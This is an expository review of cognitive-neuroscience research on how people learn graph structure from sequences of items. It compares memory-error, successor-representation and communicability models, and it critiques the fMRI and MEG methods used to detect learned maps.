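The learned matrix doesn't require mistakes at all. Lynn and colleagues discuss the successor representation, which comes from research on how agents learn from reward:

$$M = T(I - \gamma T)^{-1}$$

*M* holds the expected future visits, discounted by a factor of γ for each step of delay. If γ = $e^{-\beta}$, *M* equals the memory-error matrix up to a constant factor. A person who deliberately looks several steps ahead would therefore have the same pattern of expectations as one who tries to predict a single step but misremembers the past. The reaction-time analysis fits its own slope, so the constant factor doesn't affect the fit, and no choice of graph can distinguish the two accounts.

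Lynn and Bassett show that a third theory, the temporal context model of memory, leads to the same sum without requiring people to mistake one past item for another. In this model, people associate each new item with a slowly drifting context, a blend of recent items in which older ones fade. When D appears after A, B and C, it becomes strongly associated with C, less with B and less still with A.

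Lynn and colleagues also mention a Bayesian learner who suspects that the next item depends on more than the current one. It is reasonable for this learner to give some weight to earlier items, because many real sequences have longer patterns. This looks like an error only because the experimenters chose a walk in which the next item depends on the current one alone.

Lynn and colleagues regard the *n*-back results as evidence for memory errors rather than these alternatives. The results show that people confuse the order of recent items when tested on it, but not that this confusion drives learning in the key-press task. A more direct test would interfere with memory while people learn. If errors cause the blurring, a heavier memory load should lower β. If people are looking ahead, β should instead change with how far ahead it is useful to look.

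Brain recordings offer some support for association without errors. Benjamin, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Horizon Associative Learning Explains Human Sensitivity to Statistical and Network Structures*, used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Their 23 participants listened passively to tones on a two-community graph, with a new tone every 250 ms. By about 150 ms after a tone began, the brain response differed between steps within a community and steps between communities.

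The researchers also trained a classifier to identify a tone from the brain signal and tested how long after the tone it kept working. They discarded every stretch in which the tone came back, about 65% of the data, to avoid mistaking a repeat for a lingering trace. Accuracy decayed exponentially, and the traces of successive tones overlapped. The brain could therefore link a tone to several earlier ones because their traces were still active. The researchers used the measured overlap to calculate how novel each transition should seem, and this estimate correlated with the MEG signal.

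This makes a fading trace more plausible than repeated misremembering for fast sounds, but this may not hold for slower experiments. The researchers followed each tone for 2.5 seconds, long enough for ten tones but for fewer than two of the pictures in Karuza and colleagues' experiment. To connect pictures several steps apart, the brain would need a longer-lasting trace or some other mechanism.

### Making a graph easier to learn

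If people blur a graph in a predictable way, a teacher could in principle correct for it in advance. Qian and colleagues looked for the transition probabilities a learner should see to end up as close as possible to the true ones. Solving the formula backwards often gives negative probabilities, which are impossible, so they searched numerically for usable probabilities that minimised the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities.

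For the 15-node community graph, the best stream shows fewer crossings between communities than the true one, even though learners underestimate them. Each crossing leads an error-prone learner to link several items in the old community to the new one, and most of these links are false. With fewer crossings, the learner forms fewer false links and gets a better overall picture, but the links between communities become even harder to learn. The adjustment helps most when β is low. At β = 5, the best stream is close to the true one.

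The same method yields a different strategy for graphs without large communities. Qian and colleagues built networks of concepts from ten linear algebra textbooks, linking two concepts when they appeared in the same sentence. These networks have a dense core of common concepts and a sparser periphery. For learners with β above 0.05, the best strategy was to de-emphasise links within the core and emphasise links between peripheral concepts.

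On two of the textbook networks, blurring made a simulated error-prone learner more accurate at first than a perfect counter, because it filled in links the learner hadn't yet seen. On the 15-node community graph, the perfect counter was more accurate throughout. All these results come from simulated learners that follow the formula, so whether people would learn better from a reweighted stream remains untested.

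## Why the predicted map is spectral

Comparing the rows of the memory-error model's table of expectations gives a map of the items. Two items are close together on this map if a learner expects much the same things after both. On the 15-node community graph at β = 0.3, the two slowest patterns account for 95% of the squared distance in the map. Other models that average over walks give much the same map.

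### Sums over walks

Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation in 1993 for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, start from the value of a state *s*, which is the total reward an agent can expect from there on. A reward *t* steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full amount. The value then splits into two parts:

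$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

*R* is the reward at each state, and *M* holds the expected discounted visits, summed over walks of every length:

$$M = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t T^t = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}$$

If the food moves, the agent only has to update *R*. It can also learn *M* without first learning *T*. After each step, it combines what it has just seen with its discounted prediction from the new state, and shifts its old prediction part of the way towards the result.

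The version that Lynn and colleagues compare with their model leaves out the *t* = 0 term, which counts the current visit and matters for the map.

Communicability comes from network science. It starts from the adjacency matrix *A*, which has a 1 for every edge and a 0 everywhere else, so that $A^n$ counts the walks of *n* steps between each pair of nodes:

$$e^A = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{A^n}{n!}$$

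*A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex* (Garvert, Dolan and Behrens, 2017) used this measure partly because, unlike the successor representation, it has no free parameter to fit. But it still has a horizon. If every node has *k* links, then *A* = *kT*, and the weight on $T^n$ is $k^n/n!$. The number of walks grows as $k^n$, which partly offsets the division by *n*!, so longer walks still contribute. With four links per node, the average walk length under these weights is four steps, close to the 3.9 steps in the memory-error model at β = 0.3.

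### What averaging does to a pattern

All these matrices are weighted sums of powers of *T*. Multiplying a pattern by *T* replaces the number at each node with the average of its neighbours' numbers. If the pattern is an eigenvector, this multiplies every number by the same factor, its eigenvalue λ. A slow pattern barely shrinks, because neighbours already have similar numbers. A pattern that flips sign between neighbours comes out with its signs reversed, so its λ is negative. When every node has *k* links, *T* and the Laplacian have the same eigenvectors, and λ = 1 − μ/*k*, where μ is the pattern's Laplacian eigenvalue.

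A walk of *n* steps multiplies the pattern by $\lambda^n$. A sum that gives weight $w_n$ to walks of length *n* therefore multiplies it by $\sum_n w_n \lambda^n$. The patterns stay the same in every model, and only the multipliers differ:

$$\text{memory errors: } \frac{(1-e^{-\beta})\lambda}{1-e^{-\beta}\lambda} \qquad \text{successor: } \frac{1}{1-\gamma\lambda} \qquad \text{communicability: } e^{k\lambda}$$

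On the community graph, *T* has only five distinct eigenvalues. The table shows what happens to each, with communicability rescaled so that the constant pattern has a multiplier of 1.

| Patterns | *T* | Memory errors, β = 0.3 | Memory errors, β = 0.05 | Communicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow, separating communities (2) | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Faster (2) | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
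| Faster still (8) | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fastest (2) | −0.55 | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.002 |
| Slow patterns' share of squared distance | 58% | 95% | 99% | 99.7% |

The constant pattern is the same for every item, so it adds no distance. That leaves the two slow patterns, which put the communities at the corners of a triangle. Lowering β shrinks every pattern except the constant one, but it shrinks the fast ones far more than the slow ones, so the whole map gets smaller and its shape becomes more purely spectral.

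Counting the visit in progress weakens this effect considerably. With γ = 0.74, which corresponds to β = 0.3, the full successor representation gives the slow patterns only 65% of the squared distance. The extra term adds a component to each item that no other item shares, which pushes even close neighbours apart. A reported fit to "the successor representation" could therefore refer to either of two different maps.

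### Expecting an item and resembling it

How strongly a learner expects one item after another isn't the same thing as how close the two items are on the map. The difference matters most for the boundary items:

| Pair of items | Graph distance | Learned probability, β = 0.3 | Distance between rows of *T* | Distance between learned rows, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inner items of one community | 1 | 0.183 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
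| Two boundary items of one community | 2 | 0.095 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Linked boundary items of different communities | 1 | 0.106 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Inner item and nearest boundary item of the next community | 2 | 0.038 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Inner items of different communities | 3 | 0.014 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

At β = 0.3, a learner expects a real crossing between communities slightly more than an impossible step between the two boundary items of one community. Yet the linked pair is 2.3 times as far apart on the map as the unlinked pair. Reaction times depend on the learned probabilities, while a comparison of brain activity patterns may depend on the distances between rows. The two kinds of experiment could therefore rank these pairs in opposite orders without contradicting each other.

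The column for *T* shows that the rows of a perfect counter's table already fall into three groups, because items in the same community share neighbours. Every pair within a community is closer than every pair that spans two. Stachenfeld and colleagues show that the successor representation reproduces the community structure that an earlier imaging study found in the hippocampus, but an accurate record of single steps would also reproduce that basic grouping.

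Researchers have to look at finer differences to find evidence of longer walks. In the rows of *T*, linked boundary items are exactly as far apart as inner items of different communities, since neither pair shares a neighbour. But in the blurred map, the inner items are about 1.45 times farther apart than the linked boundary items.

### Why the lattice is harder

On the lattice, the two slowest patterns after the constant one have an eigenvalue of only 0.65. At β = 0.3, the model reduces this to 0.33. These two patterns then account for 76% of the squared distance, up from 31% in *T*. The map's total squared distance is also less than a third of the community graph's, so a brain scan has less to detect.

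The eigenvalues also explain the modular-lattice effect, people's faster responses on the community graph. If *g*(λ) is the model's multiplier for a pattern, the mean learned probability of a real transition on a graph with *n* nodes and equal degrees is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\lambda} \lambda\,g(\lambda)$$

For a perfect counter, *g*(λ) = λ, and the mean is 0.25 on both graphs. Blurring preserves large positive eigenvalues best, and the community graph has two at 0.89, so its mean is higher after blurring (0.164 against 0.119). Lynn and colleagues fitted an average slope of 735 ms per unit of probability. Multiplying this by the difference in means predicts responses about 33 ms faster on the community graph, compared with the 23 ms they measured.

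The lattice also allows a test that doesn't depend on communities. Each column is a closed loop of three nodes and each row a closed loop of five, so there are two kinds of edge. All the transitions have a true probability of 0.25, but at β = 0.3 the learner expects a step within a column with probability 0.127 and a step along a row with probability 0.111. The same slope predicts a difference of about 12 ms. Neighbours along a row are also 1.6 times as far apart on the map as neighbours in a column. Someone who represented only graph distance would show neither difference. Recency would have to be ruled out here as well, since a walk returns to a node sooner around a loop of three.

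### When some nodes have more links

The memory-error matrix and the successor representation of a random walk share eigenvectors on any graph, because both are sums of powers of *T*. These are the eigenvectors of the random-walk Laplacian, *I* − *T*, and they match those of the ordinary Laplacian only when every node has the same number of links. Stachenfeld and colleagues' statement that the successor representation shares its eigenvectors with the graph Laplacian needs this qualification.

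Communicability differs from the other two because its eigenvectors are those of *A*. In a row of three nodes, with the middle one linked to both ends, the leading eigenvector of *T* is constant, so it doesn't distinguish one node's position from another's. The leading eigenvector of *A* has the values 1, 1.41 and 1 along the row. Communicability therefore gives extra weight to well-connected nodes, even in its leading eigenvector.

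Garvert and colleagues used an irregular graph, in which nodes have different numbers of links, and also built their successor representation from *A*. Their version counts possible routes, while Stachenfeld and colleagues' version counts expected visits. On the 15-node graphs, the two versions differ only in how the discount is scaled. On an irregular graph, they can order the items differently.

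With unequal links, the eigenvectors of *T* are also no longer at right angles to each other, so we can't simply divide the squared distance between rows into a share for each pattern. A researcher has to choose a Laplacian and a measure of distance before reporting how spectral a map is.

### Grid cells as eigenvectors

So far we have used the eigenvectors to describe distances, but some researchers have proposed that individual neurons fire in patterns that match them. In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs using non-negative principal component analysis* (2016), Dordek, Soudry and colleagues simulated an animal wandering in a square box, with 625 place cells feeding a single output cell. Each connection strengthened when its place cell and the output cell were active together, while a correction kept the total strength from growing without limit. A network like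 this learns the first principal component of its input, which is the pattern of weights that captures the most variance.

When identical place fields cover a box evenly, the overlap between any two depends only on their separation, so the principal components are waves, much like the eigenvectors of a lattice graph. The output cell developed a regular firing pattern, but its peaks formed squares instead of the triangles seen in real grid cells.

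Dordek and colleagues got the triangular pattern by forbidding negative connections, because most connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory. This raised the average score for triangular regularity from 0.30 to 1.07. The input also had to average zero. Ordinary place-cell firing does not, so they used changes in firing over time or gave each place field an inhibitory surround.

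Stachenfeld and colleagues made a related proposal that uses the successor representation instead of simple place fields. In their account, a place cell's firing reflects how soon and how often the animal can expect to reach that cell's preferred place. Grid cells correspond to the eigenvectors of this predictive code, with negative values set to zero because neurons can't fire at negative rates. The brain could use the slow eigenvectors to clean up a noisy or half-learned map, and to find bottlenecks such as doorways, which make useful intermediate goals.

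The theory has an advantage over a fixed spatial grid because walls change which steps are possible and so change the eigenvectors. In simulations, the patterns lined up with the walls of a square box but took varied orientations in a circular one. They also differed more between the two halves of a trapezoid than between the two halves of a square, and repeated across alternate arms of a hairpin maze. Recordings from rodents show all these effects.

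The fit is looser in other respects:

- In a rectangular box, successor eigenvectors can have different spacings along the two walls, while a real grid usually has about the same spacing in every direction. Stachenfeld and colleagues think that extra constraints like those of Dordek and colleagues would fix this.
- Real grid cells come in at least five groups with different spacings. Dordek and colleagues' model produced two, although the ratio between them, about 1.4, was close to the measured one.
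- Place cells lie downstream of grid cells, so a theory that derives grids from places runs against the main direction of the wiring. Dordek and colleagues reply that there are also connections back, that grids disappear when experimenters silence place cells, and that place cells develop first.
- de Cothi and Barry (2020), in *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, object that the choice of how to cut continuous space into separate states is subjective. They build their predictive map from cells that respond to boundaries. This objection has little force for a graph of pictures, where the states really are separate.

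It is also unclear whether place cells carry the predictive code. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* computes successor features from simulated place cells and finds that these features resemble the firing of neurons in the subiculum, a neighbouring region that receives hippocampal output.

A more basic problem is that grid-like patterns are weak evidence that the brain's map is predictive, though they could support the idea that the brain compresses the map into a few patterns. In Dordek and colleagues' model, place cells encoded only the animal's current location and still produced grids. Almost any code in which similarity falls smoothly with distance will have wave-like components in an open box. The effects of walls are better evidence for a code based on possible movements, though walls would also affect a code for shortest routes.

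### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that the brain maps a graph could mean that the brain encodes only graph distance. It could also mean that the brain encodes a multi-step predictive distance, which depends on all the routes between two nodes, or that it contains neurons or voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures) tuned to single eigenvectors. A spectral signature in the learned distances would support the predictive claim if the prediction horizon is long, but it wouldn't establish that any neuron is tuned to a single eigenvector.

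Researchers can separate graph distance from predictive distance by comparing pairs of items that are the same number of steps apart but have different numbers of routes between them. On the community graph, the two boundary items of one community are two steps apart and connected by three two-step routes. An inner item and the nearest boundary item of the next community are also two steps apart, but only one two-step route connects them. At β = 0.3, the learned probability is 0.095 for the first pair and 0.038 for the second. Garvert and colleagues have made comparisons of this general kind with brain imaging, as have researchers recording from single neurons.

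Community labels would predict the same ordering for these pairs, so the comparison has to include them as a rival explanation. They may also be partly correct. Pudhiyidath, Morton and colleagues (2021), in *Representations of temporal community structure in hippocampus and precuneus predict inductive reasoning*, told participants that an object belonged in the ocean, the desert or the forest, and asked which of two other objects belonged there too. Neither answer was right or wrong. Their modelling suggested that people used both detailed knowledge of the sequence and abstract knowledge of the communities. The lattice and the ring avoid this complication because they have no communities.

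Another approach keeps the graph and biases the walk. If the sequence usually goes clockwise around a ring, the graph distances don't change, but the successor representation becomes lopsided because the items ahead are now more likely to come up soon. Stachenfeld and colleagues point to a similar effect in rats. When a rat repeatedly runs along a track in one direction, its place fields stretch backwards, as expected if the cells start firing in anticipation.

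We can't tell from the distances between items alone whether neurons follow single eigenvectors, but the tuning of individual neurons could show this. Suppose one population has a neuron for each item, which fires according to how strongly the animal expects that item. Another has a neuron for each eigenvector, which fires in proportion to that eigenvector's value at the current item times the model's multiplier. On a graph with equal degrees, the distances between items are identical in both populations, at least before any negative values are set to zero.

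Even then, the community graph is a poor test. Its two slow patterns have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of them is also an eigenvector. With negative values set to zero, one such mixture is positive for all five items of a single community and zero for every other item. Its values at the boundary items are 78% of those at the inner items. A neuron that followed this pattern would respond almost identically to one that had simply learned the category. The lattice and the ring also have repeated eigenvalues.

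A better graph would be irregular enough for each slow pattern to have its own eigenvalue, while still giving every node the same number of links. Experimenters could then check whether a neuron's responses across all the items follow one pattern, including a faster one that no sensible category would match. If they could also lengthen the horizon over which prediction is useful, a neuron that predicts visits to one item should respond to a wider range of items, while an eigenvector neuron should keep its pattern and change only in strength, because the eigenvectors don't depend on γ. A voxel would show the same effects only if neurons with the same pattern lay close together.

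## How fMRI can reveal a graph, and how it can mislead

Researchers use fMRI to infer the distance between two pictures in the brain's map, either from how much one picture weakens the response to the next or from how similar the two pictures' patterns of brain activity are. Both methods can detect a learned graph, but they can also appear to show one in people who have learned nothing.

Suppose someone has watched a walk on a graph of four pictures linked in a row, A–B–C–D, and is now in a scanner. The table gives invented results for one brain region.

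| Pair | Links apart | Response to the second picture | Pattern dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B and D | 2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| A and D | 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

### Repetition suppression

Neurons usually respond less to something they have just responded to. If A and B activate many of the same neurons, showing A first should weaken the response to B. This is called repetition suppression, or fMRI adaptation. Barron, Garvert and Behrens (2016), in *Repetition suppression*, note that a typical voxel contains more than 100,000 neurons, so two pictures can produce the same average response even if they activate entirely different cells. Suppression can reveal whether the pictures activate some of the same cells.

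The researcher shows the pictures in random order, with every picture following every other equally often. The researcher then regresses the response to each picture on its distance in the graph from the previous picture. In the example, the response rises by 0.19 for each extra link. The researcher checks whether this slope is reliably above zero across people. Garvert and colleagues used seven objects, which give 42 ordered pairs, and showed each pair ten times in each of three runs.

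The method assumes that more overlap causes more suppression, which recordings from single neurons only partly support. Some neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, which processes visual objects, respond equally strongly to two different pictures. Seeing one picture suppresses their response to the other, but less than repeating the same picture would. Barron and colleagues conclude that suppression depends at least partly on whether the pictures share inputs to a neuron, not just on whether the neuron fires for both. The order of the distances is therefore easier to trust than their ratios.

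A region can also inherit suppression from the regions that send it input, so an effect in the entorhinal cortex doesn't prove that the map is stored there. The referees for Garvert and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment never showed the same object twice in a row, so it couldn't confirm that the region responds less to an exact repeat. The researchers replied that entorhinal neurons in animals do show this effect, and that their conclusions didn't depend on it.

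### Representational similarity analysis

The other method compares patterns across many voxels. The researcher estimates how strongly each voxel in a region responds to each picture, then correlates the patterns for each pair of pictures. Subtracting the correlation from 1 gives the pair's dissimilarity. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that researchers can test a hypothesis by comparing the table of dissimilarities it predicts with the table from the brain.

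In the example, the dissimilarities have a correlation of 0.83 with the number of links. An ordinary significance test would mislead, because the six dissimilarities come from only four patterns and aren't independent. The researcher instead recalculates the correlation for each of the 24 possible orders of the picture labels. The true order and its mirror image, D–C–B–A, fit equally well, and better than the other 22, so the *p*-value is 2/24, or 0.083. With four pictures in a row, one person's data can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The researcher needs more pictures, or can fit each person separately and test the fits across people.

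The choice of pairs in the table also matters. In *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026) compared patterns between scanning runs, so they could also compare each object with itself. Including these self-comparisons favours any map, because an object is at distance zero from itself and also looks the same both times. Leaving them out of one analysis of the medial temporal lobe raised the *p*-value from 0.015 to 0.072.

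Pattern comparisons work only if neurons with different preferences are unevenly spread across voxels, whereas suppression can in principle show up in a single voxel. Garvert and colleagues chose suppression partly because they didn't know how far the effect would extend. Barron and colleagues found few experiments that had used both methods, but in those the results agreed closely.

### Why a good-looking plot is weak evidence

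Researchers often use multidimensional scaling to turn the table of dissimilarities into a picture. The computer places one point for each item on a flat surface and moves the points until the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of these methods in brain imaging, treats scaling as a tool for exploring data and representational similarity analysis as a tool for testing hypotheses.

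A flat plot can show structure that isn't in the table. Suppose four pictures are all equally dissimilar. They fit perfectly at the corners of a tetrahedron, but they can't all be the same distance apart on a page. By the usual least-squares measure, the best flat arrangement is a square, with opposite corners 1.41 times as far apart as neighbouring ones. If the researcher then draws lines between neighbours, the plot looks like a ring.

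A plot of the distances between pictures can look spectral even when the full set of distances is much less so. Classical scaling, a common way to make such plots, keeps only the largest components of the distance table. On the 15-node community graph, these are the two slow patterns, even for a learner who counts single transitions perfectly. The plot would therefore put the inner pictures of each community on the same spot, although they are separate in the full table.

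The analysis can also add symmetry. Kakaei and Braun (2024), in *Incidental learning of predictive temporal context within cortical representations of visual shape*, averaged each person's table over thousands of graph-preserving rearrangements of the objects. They note that this gave their plots threefold symmetry.

### Patterns close in time look alike

During a random walk on a community graph, pictures from the same community appear close together in time. fMRI noise drifts slowly, so patterns recorded close together in time tend to look alike whatever the person is seeing. Researchers who scan people during the walk may therefore find more similar patterns within communities even if nobody has learned the graph.

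Responses to successive pictures also overlap, because the blood-oxygen response to one picture typically lasts more than 12 seconds. Researchers use regression to separate these responses, but Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure*, show that this introduces its own error:

$$\hat{\beta} = \beta + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \epsilon$$

Here β holds the true patterns, *X* the expected time course of the response to each picture, and ε the noise in the scan. The last term depends on *X*, so the order and timing of the pictures affect the errors. If certain pictures usually appear close together, the errors in their estimated patterns are correlated, and the similarity table partly reflects the structure of the sequence.

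Cai and colleagues showed this with a decision-making task that had 16 states, each leading to one of two others with equal probability. Scans of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, gave a plot in which the states formed three groups that matched the task. The researchers then ran the same analysis on random numbers, and the resulting similarity table explained 84% of the variation between pairs of different states in the real table. The random numbers had no drift, so the timing of the task was enough to create the structure.

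Skipping the regression doesn't solve the problem. Cai and colleagues also analyzed scans of people at rest as if they had been doing the task, using the raw pattern six seconds after each imaginary event. Structure still appeared, and the task's timing and the drift in the scans accounted for about half of its variation.

The simplest remedy is to teach the graph with a random walk and then scan people while they see the pictures in a new random order. Pictures that are close on the graph then no longer tend to appear close together in time. But the new order may weaken what people have learned.

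Researchers can also scan people before and after learning and measure how similarity changes. This removes any similarity between pictures that existed before learning, as well as timing effects if both scans use the same order. *Mapping sequence structure in the human lateral entorhinal cortex* used before-and-after scans of 16 objects and also left out comparisons within the same block of trials.

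Researchers can also compare patterns only between separate runs, as Baram and colleagues did, because noise in one run is largely independent of noise in the next. But noise within each run still weakens the correlations, so the method underestimates similarity. At high noise levels, a picture can seem more similar to another picture than to itself. And if researchers use raw scans, comparing runs doesn't remove the overlap between real responses to pictures that appear next to each other in every run.

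Cai and colleagues' solution, Bayesian representational similarity analysis, estimates the similarity table directly from the scan and models the noise. It greatly reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it when the signal is very weak.

If people must be scanned during the walk, researchers can compare pairs with similar delays. Kakaei and Braun scanned eight people while they watched rotating shapes in an order based on the community graph. Without any correction, 613 of 758 brain areas distinguished pairs within communities from pairs between them. When Kakaei and Braun subtracted each area's average distance between patterns at each delay, 93 areas still distinguished the two kinds of pair. The researchers also repeated the test while excluding more and more of the short delays, and only 27 areas passed every time.

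In a control condition, any shape could follow any other, so the communities existed only in the analysis. The correction removed the false effects there, which is good evidence that it works. But it may be too strict, because pairs shown a few trials apart come mostly from the same community, so subtracting their average also removes part of any real community effect.

### Expectation without overlap

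Once people have learned a graph, seeing picture A may lead them to expect picture B. If expected pictures produce weaker responses, B will produce a weaker response after A even if no neurons respond to both.

This can happen when people learn pairs without being told about them. In *Unsuppressible Repetition Suppression and exemplar-specific Expectation Suppression in the Fusiform Face Area*, participants saw pairs of faces before entering the scanner. Later, faces they could predict from these pairs produced weaker responses in an area that responds strongly to faces. Unexpected repeats also produced weaker responses, so expectation can't explain all repetition suppression.

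Timing can help separate the effects of repetition and expectation. Barron and colleagues describe an experiment with tones in which repetition reduced the MEG signal 40 to 60 ms after a tone, while expectation reduced it at 100 to 200 ms. The fMRI signal is too slow to show this difference.

Random order during the scan makes the next picture unpredictable, but people may still have expectations from training. These affect representational similarity analysis less, because each picture follows all the others and the effect of any one predecessor mostly averages out. To test whether suppression comes from shared neurons or from expectation, researchers could train people on a one-way sequence and test the pairs in both directions. Shared neurons should reduce the response in either direction, but expectation should reduce it mainly in the direction people learned.

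The community graph can also distinguish expectation from overlap, if the memory-error model is right. At β = 0.3, expectation predicts a slightly weaker response to a crossing between communities than to a step between the two unlinked boundary pictures of one community, while overlap predicts a stronger response to the crossing. When β is below about 0.22, the test can't distinguish them because both predict a stronger response to the crossing.

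### Which distance, which region and whose map?

Even a real effect may not reveal which distance the brain uses. On the 15-node community graph, the number of links between two pictures correlates at 0.76 with whether they belong to different communities. Researchers can put both measures into one regression, but when the measures are this closely related, a little noise can change which one appears to fit better. If one measure is significant and the other isn't, that alone doesn't show that the first fits better.

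Separating the distances in the experiment's design is safer. Baram and colleagues taught people two graphs with the same shape but placed the 17 objects differently on each, so the distances between objects on one graph were almost unrelated to those on the other. This design shows which graph an effect follows, but it doesn't separate link distance from predictive distance.

The entorhinal cortex, where many researchers expect to find a map, is hard to scan because it lies near air-filled spaces in the skull that distort the magnetic field and weaken the signal. Baram and colleagues found no abstract map there and suggested signal loss as one possible reason. Researchers can choose scanner settings that suit the region and report the signal quality, but a negative result there will often be weak evidence against a map. The source of a positive result can also be hard to locate. Garvert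 and colleagues smoothed their scans with an 8 mm filter, which blends signals from the entorhinal cortex with those from neighbouring regions.

Choosing a region after seeing the results creates a different bias. If researchers pick the voxels with the largest distance effect and then test for a distance effect in those voxels, noise alone can produce a positive result. Using an anatomical region or a location from an earlier experiment avoids this, and Garvert and colleagues did both. They also selected voxels that distinguished linked from unlinked pairs, then tested whether those voxels distinguished pairs two links apart from those three links apart. The two comparisons are statistically independent, so choosing voxels with one doesn't bias the other.

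Averaging across participants can produce a map that none of them has. If half of them have learned only that A and B belong together, and the other half only that C and D do, the average will show both pairs.

Garvert and colleagues applied multidimensional scaling to responses averaged over 23 people. They compared the resulting layout with all 68,295 connected graphs that have the same seven nodes and the same number of links, and the true graph fitted better than almost all of them. This comparison is much stronger evidence than the layout alone. But it varies only the links and uses the same averaged data each time, so it can't show how many participants had a map like the average. To find that out, researchers need to fit each person's data separately and report how much the fits vary.

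### Simulating the community experiment

A simulation can show whether an experiment could detect a map if one existed. Ellis, Baldassano and colleagues introduced a program that measures the noise in real scans and generates artificial scans with similar noise (*Facilitating open-science with realistic fMRI simulation*, 2020). They used it to simulate the fMRI experiment of Schapiro and colleagues, in which 20 people saw Hamiltonian walks on the community graph.

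The researchers arranged the 15 pictures in a two-dimensional layout of the graph and converted each position into a pattern across 442 voxels, keeping the distances between pictures the same. They then added the slow blood response and the noise, and ran the original analysis. They varied the strength of the signal and how tightly each community clustered, from all the pictures in a community having the same pattern to all linked pictures being equally far apart.

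The simulation reproduced the original result with plausible signal strengths. Ellis and colleagues conclude that the experiment had enough power, but they tuned the signal to match the published effect and placed it in the region where the original analysis had found that effect. If noise had inflated the original result, the simulation would overestimate the experiment's power. It also left out head movement and assumed the same kind of noise throughout the brain.

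A weaker signal with tight clusters gave the same result as a stronger signal with loose ones. The original analysis tested only whether patterns were more similar within communities than between them, so it couldn't distinguish a set of category labels from a graded map.

The simulations also varied the time between pictures, which was 1, 3 or 5 seconds in the original experiment. Longer gaps strengthened the effect until the shortest gap reached 5 seconds, after which further increases made little difference. But longer gaps mean fewer pictures in a scan of fixed length. With the total time held constant, adding two seconds to the gaps helped slightly if the communities were at least somewhat clustered, but adding more generally weakened the effect. Ellis and colleagues judge that the original timing was close to the best available.

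They expected random order to help, as it usually does in simpler fMRI experiments. Instead, it weakened the effect with the original gaps and helped only a little with longer ones. Overlapping responses may be the reason. On a Hamiltonian walk, most consecutive pictures belong to the same community, so the overlap makes the responses to pictures within a community look more alike. Random order removes this boost. A simulation could measure the boost by giving all 15 pictures unrelated patterns and keeping the Hamiltonian order. Any community effect would then come from the order of the pictures rather than a learned map.

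## fMRI studies of community structure

Schapiro and colleagues followed their behavioural experiments with the first brain scans of people who had learned a community graph. They scanned 20 participants during Hamiltonian walks, after the participants had watched a random walk. The researchers moved a small cube-shaped window through the brain and, at each position, measured how similar the activity patterns were for pairs of pictures. They compared pairs from the same community with pairs from different communities that were the same number of steps apart on the walk, so drift in the scanner signal can't easily explain a difference in similarity.

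Patterns were more similar within communities in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region on the side of the frontal lobe, and in parts of the temporal lobe. Kakaei and Braun note that these effects were in association areas, which combine information from several sources, not in the visual areas that respond selectively to objects.

Schapiro and colleagues also cite fMRI adaptation as evidence. As Pudhiyidath and colleagues describe the result, activity in the inferior frontal gyrus rose as more pictures from the same community appeared, although repetition suppression should have weakened it. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, was also higher during a visit to a community than at the boundaries, but activity patterns there were no more similar within communities than between them.

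The rise makes the pattern result harder to interpret. A region that tracks the current situation could settle into one state during each visit. All five pictures would then share part of their pattern because of when they appeared, and the same picture shown alone might not evoke that state. Matching the number of steps between pictures doesn't rule out this explanation.

The Hamiltonian order also makes it hard to tell which distance the activity patterns follow. A walk has to enter each community through one boundary picture and leave through the other, so these two unlinked pictures always appear four steps apart during a visit. Linked boundary pictures from different communities appear one step apart when the walk crosses between them. Graph distance and the slowest patterns rank these two kinds of pair in opposite orders, but the pairs can't be matched for delay within a single lap.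 Drift would make the linked pair look more alike, so finding the unlinked pair more alike despite this would be good evidence against a map of graph distance. An average over all the pairs within each community can't provide that evidence.

### The hippocampus

Schapiro's group studied the hippocampus in *Statistical learning of temporal community structure in the hippocampus* (2016). Activity patterns there were also more similar for pictures from the same community, particularly in the right anterior hippocampus. Activity was lower at boundaries than inside communities. The hippocampus's connectivity with other regions (how closely their activity rises and falls together) also reflected the communities.

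The three measures differ in how directly they test for a map. Lower activity at a boundary could mean that the hippocampus registers a change of context, and a change in connectivity could come from attention. Only the pattern comparison concerns the relations between individual pictures, but it again compares averages within and between communities.

### How a network could learn the communities

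In the 2013 paper, Schapiro and colleagues propose that people learn events in the same way they learn semantic categories. A neural network trained on facts about animals comes to represent a robin and a canary similarly because the same predictions, such as having wings and laying eggs, hold for both. Likewise, if a network learns to predict the next picture from the current one, pictures in the same community should acquire similar internal representations because they have similar successors.

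A simplified network shows how this relates to a spectral map. Suppose a linear network minimises squared error and has only three hidden units. It can't reproduce all 15 rows of the transition matrix, so its error is lowest when it keeps the three patterns with the largest eigenvalues. On the community graph, these are the constant pattern and the two slow ones, so the network produces the spectral layout.

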